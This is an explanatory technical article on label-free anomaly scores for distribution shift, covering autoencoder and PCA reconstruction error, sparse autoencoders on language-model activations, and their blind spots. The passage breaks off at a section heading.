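# Label-free anomaly scores for detecting distribution shift in neural network activations

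## What are activations, distribution shift and label-free anomaly scores?

A neural network is trained on a fixed collection of examples, and its answers are dependable only for inputs that resemble them. After deployment the inputs can change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty or a bank starts lending in a new country. The network's output does not flag such changes. A classifier divides a total probability of one among the classes it was trained on, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence. An anomaly score is a number that monitoring software computes for each input to warn of such changes. It should rise as the input becomes less like the reference data, a set of inputs that someone has chosen to treat as normal.

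Two such scores use the network's activations, which are its internal numbers. One is the error that a second network, an autoencoder, makes when it compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it. The other is the loss of a classifier head, the part of a network that turns activations into class probabilities. Neither requires the right answer for the input, so an operator can compute both while the model is running.

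### From an input to an activation

A neural network might sort small colour photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the network as a list of 3,072 numbers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights. The list a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the last activation before the output has 512 numbers.

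The classifier head turns those 512 numbers into one raw output per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for airplane, 4.0 for cat and 0.5 for truck. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.046, 0.926 and 0.028. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common detection methods by whether they use the activation just before the head or the logits after it.

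Language models follow the same scheme, but each layer produces a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). The model first looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, then computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total of the embedding and the layers' results the residual stream. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined in *At the Edge of Understanding*, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. Anyone who wants a single score for the prompt has to pick a layer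 and decide how to combine the tokens' activations.

### What can shift

A distribution describes which inputs turn up, how often, and with which right answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the reference data, *p*, and that of the data met in deployment, *q*. With *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer, there are two ways to factor the reference distribution:

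p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model was not trained on. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane has no correct label to choose.

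Label shift changes the proportions of the classes, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y) (*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, 2021). In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton simulated label shift by removing some images of one class, such as zeros, from a set of handwritten digits.

In the remaining case, the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), changes. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cough, which suggests a cold in an ordinary year but suggested COVID-19 during the pandemic.

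Sources name these shifts inconsistently. The textbook calls the cough example "label shift", Hodge and colleagues use that term for new classes, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "semantic" and "label" shift as synonyms. Researchers who study data streams call a change in p(x) alone "virtual drift" and a change in p(y | x) "real drift". Checking which factor has changed is safer than relying on the name.

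Label-free scores cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), if the input distribution p(x) stays the same. A detector that uses only inputs computes some function s(x). If p(x) is unchanged, the distribution of s(x) is too, so any average, histogram or test over its values can differ only by chance. This also applies to scores computed from activations or logits, because a network with fixed weights computes both from x alone.

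Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used data on 1.37 million consumer loans and changed the relation between applications and outcomes while leaving the applications untouched. Four label-free monitors, which tracked the model's scores, its input features, and the entropy and confidence of its predictions, showed exactly zero change in every time window. This was guaranteed because none of the four uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the logic. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found the same pattern on artificial data streams, where a detector that used only inputs caught a covariate shift within 1,000 samples but missed every shift that changed only the rule linking inputs to answers.

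Real changes are often mixed. In an epidemic, more people cough, so p(x) changes along with what a cough indicates. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed drift as detectable, but only the extra coughing sets off the alarm.

### One input or a stream, and two senses of "label-free"

Detection covers two tasks. In the first, the detector flags a single input if its anomaly score is at or above a threshold. An input that actually comes from a distribution other than the reference distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). In the second task, the detector takes a batch of recent inputs from a stream and tests whether the batch as a whole could have come from the reference distribution. It usually does this with a two-sample test, a statistical comparison of two sets of values.

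A method that succeeds at one task can fail at the other. In the batch of digits with too few zeros, every image is an ordinary digit, so a detector that looks at images one by one has nothing to flag, but a count of the predicted classes can reveal the gap. A single bizarre image among ten thousand normal ones, however, hardly changes any statistic of the batch. Rabanser and colleagues say that their batch tests cannot decide whether a given sample is in or out of distribution. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) points out that single-input methods can miss changes in a population.

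"Label-free" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the detector needs no labels in training or none in deployment. An autoencoder meets both conditions because it learns to reconstruct activations without labels, although the network that produced the activations may well have been trained with them. A classifier head trained on labelled examples meets only the second condition. The second is the one that matters to an operator, because reference data often come with labels and new data rarely do. Solozobov puts the wait for a confirmed label at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. A monitor that counts the model's mistakes is of little use during that time.

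### How researchers grade a detector

Researchers test a single-input detector on inputs they know to be reference or shifted. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random reference input, with ties counted as half. Suppose five reference inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five shifted inputs score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The shifted input with score 4 scores higher than three reference inputs, those with 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The shifted input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

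AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but an alarm has to use one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of reference inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted inputs. With only five shifted inputs, the detector has to catch all five to reach 95%, so the threshold has to be 4. The reference inputs with scores 5 and 8 then trigger false alarms, and the rate is 40%.

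Many papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of the *reference* inputs pass, and report the share of shifted inputs that also pass. For the same ten scores, this threshold is just above 8, so the shifted inputs with scores of 4, 6 and 7 pass and the figure is 60%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both versions in the literature under the name "FPR@95", so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

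A score can have a respectable AUROC and still miss many shifted inputs. The same authors tested ODIN, a score built on a classifier's highest softmax probability, with a network trained on ten classes of everyday photographs. At a single threshold that falsely flagged 5% of normal images, ODIN missed 4% of the shifted images from one collection and 51% of those from another, a set of photographed house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still 0.90.

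### Why look at activations

A monitor can examine activations, the numbers from which the model computes its answer, instead of raw inputs, which have two drawbacks. Images and texts have very many dimensions, and statistical tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Much of the variation in pixels also has no bearing on the model's answer. Rabanser and colleagues compared two-sample tests on raw pixels, on several compressed versions of them and on the outputs of a trained classifier. Across the image shifts they tried, the classifier's outputs worked best.

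The drawback is that a network discards information as it processes an input. Many different inputs produce the same or nearly the same activation, so a shift that is obvious in the inputs can be missing from the activations. Rabanser and colleagues conceded this but guessed that it would be exceedingly rare without an adversary.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that guess is optimistic, at least for new classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' activations landed among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard detector, measures how far an activation lies from the reference mean in units of the reference data's spread in each direction. Using a separate mean for each class, it reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely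 above chance. A network trained on more than three classes should keep more features, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Even a linear classifier given activations from both normal and shifted images could not fully separate the harder sets.

Earlier layers contain some information that the last layer lacks. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced corrupted photographs through a vision transformer. These largely overlapped with normal photographs in the final layer, but layers 4 and 7 separated them more clearly. The final layer worked best for some other shifts, so no single layer is best for detecting every shift.

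### "Unlike the training data" in a language model

Even a narrow system can have more than one definition of normal. Hodge and colleagues consider a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training set may contain too few examples for the detector to learn it. The rare sign may therefore be "out of distribution" if normal is defined by the training set, but not if it is defined by the intended use.

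One can inspect the training set of a small image classifier, but rarely that of a model trained on much of the web. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. They note that most of the leading ones are closed or available only as weights, so the training data can't be examined. The deeper difficulty they see is that these models have no fixed list of classes, so there is no obvious boundary between inputs that are in and out of distribution. Their benchmark uses familiar objects rather than unseen categories, and collects ones that training has probably neglected, such as objects at the edge of a scene or in an unusual form.

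Suresh and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling the training data. They trained a small character-level language model from scratch on 650 million tokens of simple stories generated by GPT-4. These stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so typing errors are unfamiliar to this model, as they would not be to a model trained on the web.

The Llama 3.1 8B experiment had no such control. Its autoencoder was trained on layer 19 activations from a large public collection of chatbot conversations, so a high reconstruction error means that an activation is unlike those from chat logs. Tax law or old Fortran code might well score high, although Llama's training data probably included plenty of both. If an operator refitted the autoencoder on last month's traffic, the error would instead measure departure from that traffic, and tax law would score low if last month's users were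 accountants.

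## How does an autoencoder's reconstruction error measure how unfamiliar an activation is?

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a vector of the original length. The code is restricted, usually by having fewer numbers than the activation, so the autoencoder cannot copy every vector exactly. Training on reference activations makes it use this limited capacity to encode the patterns they share. The autoencoder should reconstruct an activation with different patterns less accurately. The reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, serves as the anomaly score.

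### The procedure

1. Choose a layer of the trained network and leave the network's weights frozen.
2. Run the reference data through the network.
3. Store the chosen layer's activation for every image, or for every token of every text.
4. Fit the autoencoder to most of the stored activations by making its average reconstruction error as small as the restriction on the code allows.
5. Run the fitted autoencoder on the remaining reference activations and record their errors.
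6. For each new input, compute the same layer's activation, rebuild it, and compare its error with the recorded ones.

Step 5 needs separate data because the autoencoder has adapted to the activations it was fitted on. It tends to reconstruct them with lower error than fresh normal activations, so a threshold based on those errors would cause too many false alarms. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 90% of a collection of educational web text for training and kept 10% for evaluation.

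The comparison in step 6 is necessary because the size of an error depends on the layer and on how well the autoencoder fits. Suresh and colleagues divided each error by the median error on the autoencoder's training data, so that a value of 1 is typical. Another option is to report the share of held-out errors that the new error exceeds. Neither number is the probability that something is wrong, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, warns against reading the error that way. An error above 99% of the held-out errors is rare among normal inputs, but how often such an error comes from a shifted input depends on how common shifted inputs are.

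### Principal component analysis

The simplest version of step 4 is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no neural network. It finds the directions in which the reference activations vary most. Let μ be the mean of the *N* reference activations z₁, …, z_N. Their covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its direction. PCA keeps the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and makes them the columns of a matrix U. For a new activation z, the rebuilt version and the error are

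ẑ = μ + U Uᵀ (z − μ)

error(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖²

The product Uᵀ(z − μ) is the code, a list of *k* coordinates. Multiplying it by U and adding μ turns it back into a full-length vector.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the reference activations are centred at zero and lie along the direction (1,1), like (−2,−2) and (4,4). With *k* = 1, U is the single column (1,1)/√2. For the point (3,1), the code is (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83. Multiplying U by the code gives the reconstruction, (2,2). This differs from (3,1) by (1,−1), so the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

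The point (2,2) is the closest point to (3,1) on the reference line, so the error is the squared distance from (3,1) to that line. With more dimensions, it is the squared distance to a flat *k*-dimensional subspace through the reference mean. The error ignores position within the subspace, so the point (100,100) has an error of zero, although its Mahalanobis distance would be large.

### Why the best linear autoencoder gives the same score

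A linear autoencoder multiplies a centred activation by a matrix W₁ to get a code of *k* numbers, then multiplies the code by a second matrix W₂ to reconstruct the activation. The reconstruction always lies in the subspace spanned by the *k* columns of W₂. The point in that subspace nearest to the activation is its perpendicular projection, so the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error for a given subspace is the one that projects activations perpendicularly onto it.

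The best subspace is the one with the least total squared error on the reference activations. By the Pythagorean theorem, an activation's squared length is the sum of its projection's squared length and its squared error. For example, the squared length of (3,1) is 10, which splits into 8 for its projection (2,2) and 2 for the error. The total squared length of the reference activations is fixed, so minimizing the error means keeping as much squared length as possible. The *k* directions with the greatest variance keep the most, and these are the directions PCA selects. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) derives this result from a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936.

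The two matrices are not unique. In the example, the encoder could average the two coordinates of (3,1) to get 2, and the decoder could multiply (1,1) by 2. Or the encoder could add them to get 4, and the decoder could multiply (0.5,0.5) by 4. Both pairs produce (2,2), so they give the same error.

Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared-error loss of a linear network with one hidden layer is a global minimum, as *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) recounts. There is therefore little reason to train a linear autoencoder step by step for this score, since a single matrix decomposition gives the same answer.

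### Curved sets of activations

A flat subspace describes reference activations poorly when they lie on a curve. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at zero. PCA with one direction loses half of their squared length on average. PCA with two directions rebuilds every point in the plane perfectly, so the operator can't use the error to distinguish points on the circle from other points in the plane.

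A non-linear autoencoder adds layers with non-linear functions to the encoder and decoder, so it can follow the curve. The encoder could store just the angle θ, and the decoder could return (cos θ, sin θ). Every point on the circle then has zero error. The point (0,0) has an error of 1, even though it is the mean of the reference data.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is at least the squared distance from the activation to the nearest vector the decoder can produce. In PCA the two are equal, because PCA always reconstructs an activation as the nearest vector it can produce. A non-linear encoder has learned to choose good codes for reference activations, but for an unfamiliar one it may choose a code that decodes to a more distant vector, which makes the error larger than the squared distance. A flexible autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar activations well, so the score can miss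 them.

Kernel PCA handles curves without training a network. It transforms the activations with a fixed non-linear function and then applies PCA. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described each activation by its similarity to 2,048 reference activations, or landmarks. The similarity between activations *a* and *b* was exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The reconstruction error is a distance in the space of transformed activations. If γ is very large, every activation is similar only to itself and PCA finds no shared pattern, while a very small γ reduces the method to ordinary PCA.

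Fang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with four collections of shifted photographs. With activations scaled to length 1, ordinary PCA had an average AUROC of 0.839, and PCA with the kernel had 0.910. The best landmarks were reference images on which the classifier was least confident. Landmarks picked at random gave 0.872, so the choice of landmarks accounted for about half of the gain.

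### Feature reconstruction error, 2020 to 2022

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) were early to apply this score to the activations of deep networks, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. They called it the feature reconstruction error and used the distance instead of its square, which leaves the ranking of inputs, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

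They had also fitted probability distributions to the compressed codes, but they saw that this approach can miss an unfamiliar activation if its code is ordinary, just as (3,1) has the same code as (2,2). The reconstruction error measures the part of the activation that the code leaves out.

One of their tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the layer nearest the output, where each activation has 512 numbers, 29 directions were enough to capture 99.5% of the variance. Reference activations barely varied in the other 483 directions, so an unfamiliar activation could stand out there. Activations at two earlier layers were much less compressible. Capturing 99.5% of the variance took 239 of 256 directions at one and 463 of 512 at the other.

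With photographed house numbers as the shifted data, the AUROC was 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, compared with 0.934 for a score based on the classifier's softmax probabilities. At the two inner layers, however, the AUROC was 0.485 (slightly worse than chance) and 0.772. Kernel PCA raised these to 0.924 and 0.985, which suggests that the activations at those layers lie on curved sets.

The experiment relied more on labels and shifted data than the basic procedure does. The researchers fitted a separate subspace for each class, which requires labelled reference data. They also used a separate set of shifted images to help choose how much variance to keep, which an operator with no examples of a shift cannot do.

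In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) later applied PCA to factory inspection without class labels. They fitted it only to an ImageNet-trained network's activations for photographs of flawless products. On MVTec, a collection of 15 kinds of object and surface, the method detected defective items with an average AUROC of 0.984. The best competing method, PatchCore, which compares activations with a stored bank of reference activations, scored higher, at 0.991.

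In a companion paper, *FRE* (2022), Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues also located the defects. An inner layer of an image network has a group of numbers for each position in the image. They averaged the difference between the original and rebuilt activation at each position, then enlarged the result into a heat map. With a ResNet-50, the method distinguished defective pixels from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.82 for an autoencoder trained on the pixels themselves. Beyond the network's own computation, the method needs only two matrix multiplications per image, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

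These results are dated, and the plain linear score did not work well on a larger problem. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Fang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of only 0.575 for PCA on unscaled activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code that is longer than the activation. The one that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 possible features for an activation of 4,096 numbers. The restriction is that only a few features may be non-zero at once. He and colleagues write the encoder and decoder as

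f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

x is the activation and f is the code. In the basic version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the fixed offset b_dec.

Without a further constraint, so many features could rebuild almost anything. One way to force sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds the total strength of the features to the training loss:

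loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Suresh and colleagues kept every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

The L1 penalty also leaves some error on familiar activations. Suppose an activation consists of one feature's direction with strength *a*, and the SAE reconstructs it with strength *f*. The loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With *a* = 3 and λ = 0.4, the best *f* is 2.8, so the squared error is 0.04 even though the SAE has exactly the right feature.

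A top-k SAE keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero, instead of using such a penalty. Karmacharya et al. used 2,048 features for a vision transformer and kept 128 of them at two earlier layers and 384 at two later ones. They note that a fixed number may be too rigid, since some normal images need fewer features than others. He et al. used a third design, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active features, so this number can vary from token to token.

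An SAE's design determines whether an unfamiliar activation can raise the reconstruction error or the number of active features. In a top-k SAE, at most *k* features can be active, so an activation that needs more has a larger error. An SAE with an L1 penalty can instead activate extra features and keep the error low. Suresh and colleagues chose the L1 design because they also wanted to measure the number of active features. Their SAE energy score combines the error with a penalty for rarely active features.

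In the two-number example, suppose a top-k SAE has two features, with directions (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. For the point (3,1), their strengths are about 2.83 and 1.41. With *k* = 2, the SAE returns (3,1) exactly. With *k* = 1, it keeps only the first feature and returns (2,2), with a squared error of 2. It can then produce only vectors on two rays from the origin, one for each feature. A real top-k SAE has a separate flat piece for each possible selection of *k* features, and the error reflects the activation's distance from this enormous collection.

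This interpretation is looser with an L1 penalty, which sets no hard limit on the number of active features, so the decoder may be able to produce nearly any vector. The error then depends mostly on whether the encoder, which learned to use few features on reference data, outputs a good combination of features for the new activation.

Part of an SAE's reconstruction does the same job as PCA. PCA can represent the line through (1,1) and (−1,−1) with one direction because its coordinates can be negative, but an SAE's feature activations cannot be negative, so it needs two features pointing in opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and found many such pairs among the features active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some frequently active features reconstructed the first principal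 component of the residual stream.

### Choices that change the score

A bottleneck with too few directions or active features gives normal activations large errors, which can hide an unusual one, while a bottleneck with too many lets the autoencoder reconstruct unusual activations too. The best size depends on the method. In the ImageNet experiments, the landmark version of kernel PCA needed to keep over 99% of the variance, while a version based on random functions worked better with a smaller share.

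A separate subspace for each class can describe activations more closely without using more directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared one shared PCA subspace with the subspace of the class the network predicted. The class-specific error did better in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. Fitting the class subspaces requires labels, but using them in deployment does not. They also chose the number of PCA dimensions using only reference data, so an operator without examples of a shift could do the same.

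**Layer.** In the ResNet-50 that Fang and colleagues tested, the landmark version's AUROC rose from 0.679 at the first of four blocks to 0.910 at the last. But layers near the middle worked best for locating factory defects, because they retain more information about position. Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing the layer with held-out validation data and suggest middle to late layers for language models.

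An operator can also monitor several layers and average their scores. Karmacharya and colleagues found a plain average competitive with more elaborate weightings, although they averaged similarities between SAE codes instead of errors. To average errors, the operator would first need to scale them by typical reference values for each layer, because SAEs fit some layers better than others. When He and colleagues measured the share of the activations' variance that their larger SAE reproduced, one early attention layer had a markedly lower share than the others.

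**Combining tokens.** To score a whole prompt, an operator can take the average or the maximum of its tokens' errors. Suppose 99 tokens in a prompt have a scaled error of 1 and one has an error of 51. The average is 1.5, the same as for a prompt in which all 100 tokens have an error of 1.5, but the maximum is 51 for the first prompt and 1.5 for the second. The maximum is therefore suited to detecting a short strange string inside ordinary text, while the average suits text that is slightly unfamiliar throughout.

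The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the prompt. If each normal token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding a threshold, independently of the others, a normal prompt has about a 10% chance of being flagged at 100 tokens and about a 63% chance at 1,000, so the threshold has to depend on length. Suresh and colleagues averaged over tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses attention pooling, which weights tokens unequally, and reports better detection of unfamiliar text in summarization and translation.

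**Dividing by the norm.** The raw error grows with the activation's norm, which is its length as a vector. The point (3,1) has a squared error of 2, while (30,10), which lies in the same direction, has a squared error of 200. Dividing by the squared norm gives 2/10 and 200/1,000, which are both 0.2. For data centred at zero, this ratio is the squared sine of the angle between the activation and the subspace, so an activation no longer looks anomalous just because it is large, or normal just because it is small.

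The same adjustment can also be made before fitting. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scale each activation to length 1 and then subtract the mean of the scaled activations. In the ImageNet test by Fang and colleagues, scaling first raised PCA's average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.839. They say scaling helps because PCA subtracts the reference mean from every activation. If shifted activations have very different norms, that mean is far from their own centre and the projection is misleading.

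Dividing the error afterwards has worked less well. The earlier conference paper *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that the researchers who introduced this correction still found it insufficient and combined it with other scores. Either adjustment also discards information about an activation's length. If a shift makes activations ten times longer without changing their direction, as from (3,1) to (30,10), the adjusted score stays the same.

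## When does reconstruction error miss a shift or flag normal inputs?

Training makes an autoencoder's reconstruction error small on the reference data but doesn't constrain its error on other inputs. The error therefore works as an anomaly score only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Sometimes it reconstructs them very well, and the score misses the shift. An autoencoder with too little capacity can also reconstruct some normal inputs so poorly that the detector flags them.

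### Zero error far from the data

In the two-number example, the reference activations lie along the line through (−2,−2) and (4,4). The point (3,1) is near them and has an error of 2. The point (50,50) is far from all of them but has an error of 0 because it lies on the same line, so the score wrongly ranks it as less anomalous than (3,1).

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every well-trained linear autoencoder has this blind spot, building on work that Bourlard and Kamp published in 1988. Let the columns of U be the *k* directions that PCA keeps, and take any point a = μ + Uc, where c is a list of *k* numbers. Its reconstruction is

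â = μ + U Uᵀ(a − μ) = μ + U(UᵀU)c = μ + Uc = a

The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so UᵀU is the identity matrix and the error is exactly zero for any c.

The second half of the proof shows that such a point can be far from all the data. Projecting onto a subspace never lengthens a distance, so two points are at least as far apart as their PCA codes. We can move c outwards from the edge of the reference codes until it is as far as we like from all of them. The point a is then at least that far from every reference activation, and its error is still zero.

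The same proof covers a trained linear autoencoder, because the best-fitting one gives the same reconstructions as PCA. An attacker can also use the zero-error regions to construct inputs that score low.

The proof does not establish how often real shifts stay within the subspace PCA keeps, where reconstruction error misses them. In the ResNet-18 test by Ndiour and colleagues, PCA kept 29 of 512 directions at the last layer. A displacement in a random direction would have, on average, about 6% of its squared length inside that subspace, and the reconstruction error would include the rest. The main concern is shifts that push activations further along directions in which normal data already vary, for example by making a familiar feature much stronger than usual.

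### Beyond the edge of the data

Non-linear autoencoders can fail in the same way. For the diagonal example, an encoder with one ReLU unit could compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4), and a decoder could return (h − 4)/2 for both coordinates. This reconstructs every point on the diagonal from (−2,−2) to (4,4) exactly. It also reconstructs (50,50) with zero error, because h is 104 and the decoder returns (50,50). Along the diagonal, the error rises only below (−2,−2), where the sum is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. For (−50,−50), the decoder returns (−2,−2), which gives an error of 4,608.

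Larger ReLU networks have many such units, each of which switches on or off at some boundary. As an input moves away from the data, it eventually crosses the last of these boundaries. Beyond it, the same units stay active, so the network is a linear function and can have a linear autoencoder's blind spots. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the error rises slowly with distance. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on a single cluster of 100 points and on a banana-shaped set, and both had areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. For the single cluster, the error in that area was lower than in much of the region where the training points lay.

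Sigmoid units reduce this problem because their output levels off for very large and very small inputs. As a point moves far from the data, its reconstruction stops moving with it, so the error grows. On the single cluster, the low-error area of a sigmoid autoencoder ended about where the data ended. With two clusters, a band of low error appeared between them, where the units that reconstructed each cluster overlapped. Deep networks of sigmoid units are also harder to train. Levelling off seems more relevant than smoothness, which is Bouman and Heskes's explanation for the difference from ReLU. Softplus is smooth but grows almost linearly for large inputs, so it should extrapolate much as ReLU does.

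Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to a code of two numbers. They decoded codes from outside the region that the training digits occupied and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the resulting images. One of these images shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When they trained on 0s and 1s instead, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

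The decoder had produced these images itself, so it could already output them, which is not guaranteed for real unfamiliar inputs. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu et al., 2026) reproduced the two-number autoencoder and tested it on the real digits missing from its training set, where its AUROC was 0.866. An autoencoder can therefore score fairly well on a benchmark despite severe blind spots.

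With some random seeds and choices of digits, Bouman and Heskes could not easily find a blind spot. In some runs, a blind spot disappeared after one training epoch (a pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Bouman and Heskes advise looking for blind spots before relying on a detector, because an operator who has only normal data cannot tell from the training loss whether the final network has one.

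One of the low-error areas was harmless because it corresponded to slanted 1s, which were uncommon in the training data but still 1s. An autoencoder has to extrapolate a little, or it would flag every unusual normal input.

### Too wide or too narrow

The range of an autoencoder is the set of vectors that its decoder can return. Yamaç and colleagues use it to describe two opposite failures. Suppose that normal activations form two groups, one along the horizontal axis, like (3,0), and one along the vertical axis, like (0,3). Ideally, the range would contain only the two axes, but a linear autoencoder that reconstructs (3,0) and (0,3) exactly must also reconstruct their sum, (3,3), which belongs to neither group. Its range is the whole plane, so every point in the plane has zero error.

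If PCA keeps only one direction, it can't reconstruct all the normal inputs. When the two groups vary equally, all directions fit equally well, and PCA might pick the diagonal. It then reconstructs the normal input (3,0) as (1.5,1.5), with a squared error of 4.5, while the anomaly (3,3) still has an error of zero.

Yamaç and colleagues trained three autoencoders on toy data of this kind, with anomalies that lay between the groups:

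| Autoencoder | Mean distance, held-out normal points | Mean distance, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code (too wide) | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| Linear, one-number code (too narrow) | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |

A narrow autoencoder also tends to keep what the groups have in common and drop what distinguishes them. If there are ten equally common groups and a direction has a variance of 5 in one group and none in the others, its variance averaged over the groups is 0.5. PCA therefore ranks it below a direction with a variance of 1 in all ten. This is a reason to fit a separate subspace to each class, which worked better in the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

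The handwritten digits include both a visible and a hidden anomaly. With 4s, 5s and 7s as the normal data, Yamaç and colleagues widened the code to nine numbers and trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct the first one's codes. This gave two scores, an image error and a code error. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of normal images exceeded at least one.

The image error caught 88% of the 8s, and the code error only 12%. Yamaç and colleagues explain that an 8 differs from the normal digits mostly in ways the first encoder cannot represent, so the difference appears in the image error but not in the code. The image error caught 12% of the 1s, and the code error 58%. The first autoencoder could rebuild a 1 from what it had learned on 4s, 5s and 7s, so the anomaly remained in the code. The second autoencoder then altered it, often towards a 7. Together, the two scores still missed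 40% of the 1s and 87% of the 9s, which are close to normal digits pixel by pixel.

In the same test, the detector flagged 8.3% of the 5s and 3.8% of the 4s, although both were normal inputs. A threshold set on held-out reference data fixes the overall false-alarm rate, so if one group is reconstructed poorly, it receives a larger share of the false alarms without raising the total.

### When simpler inputs look more normal

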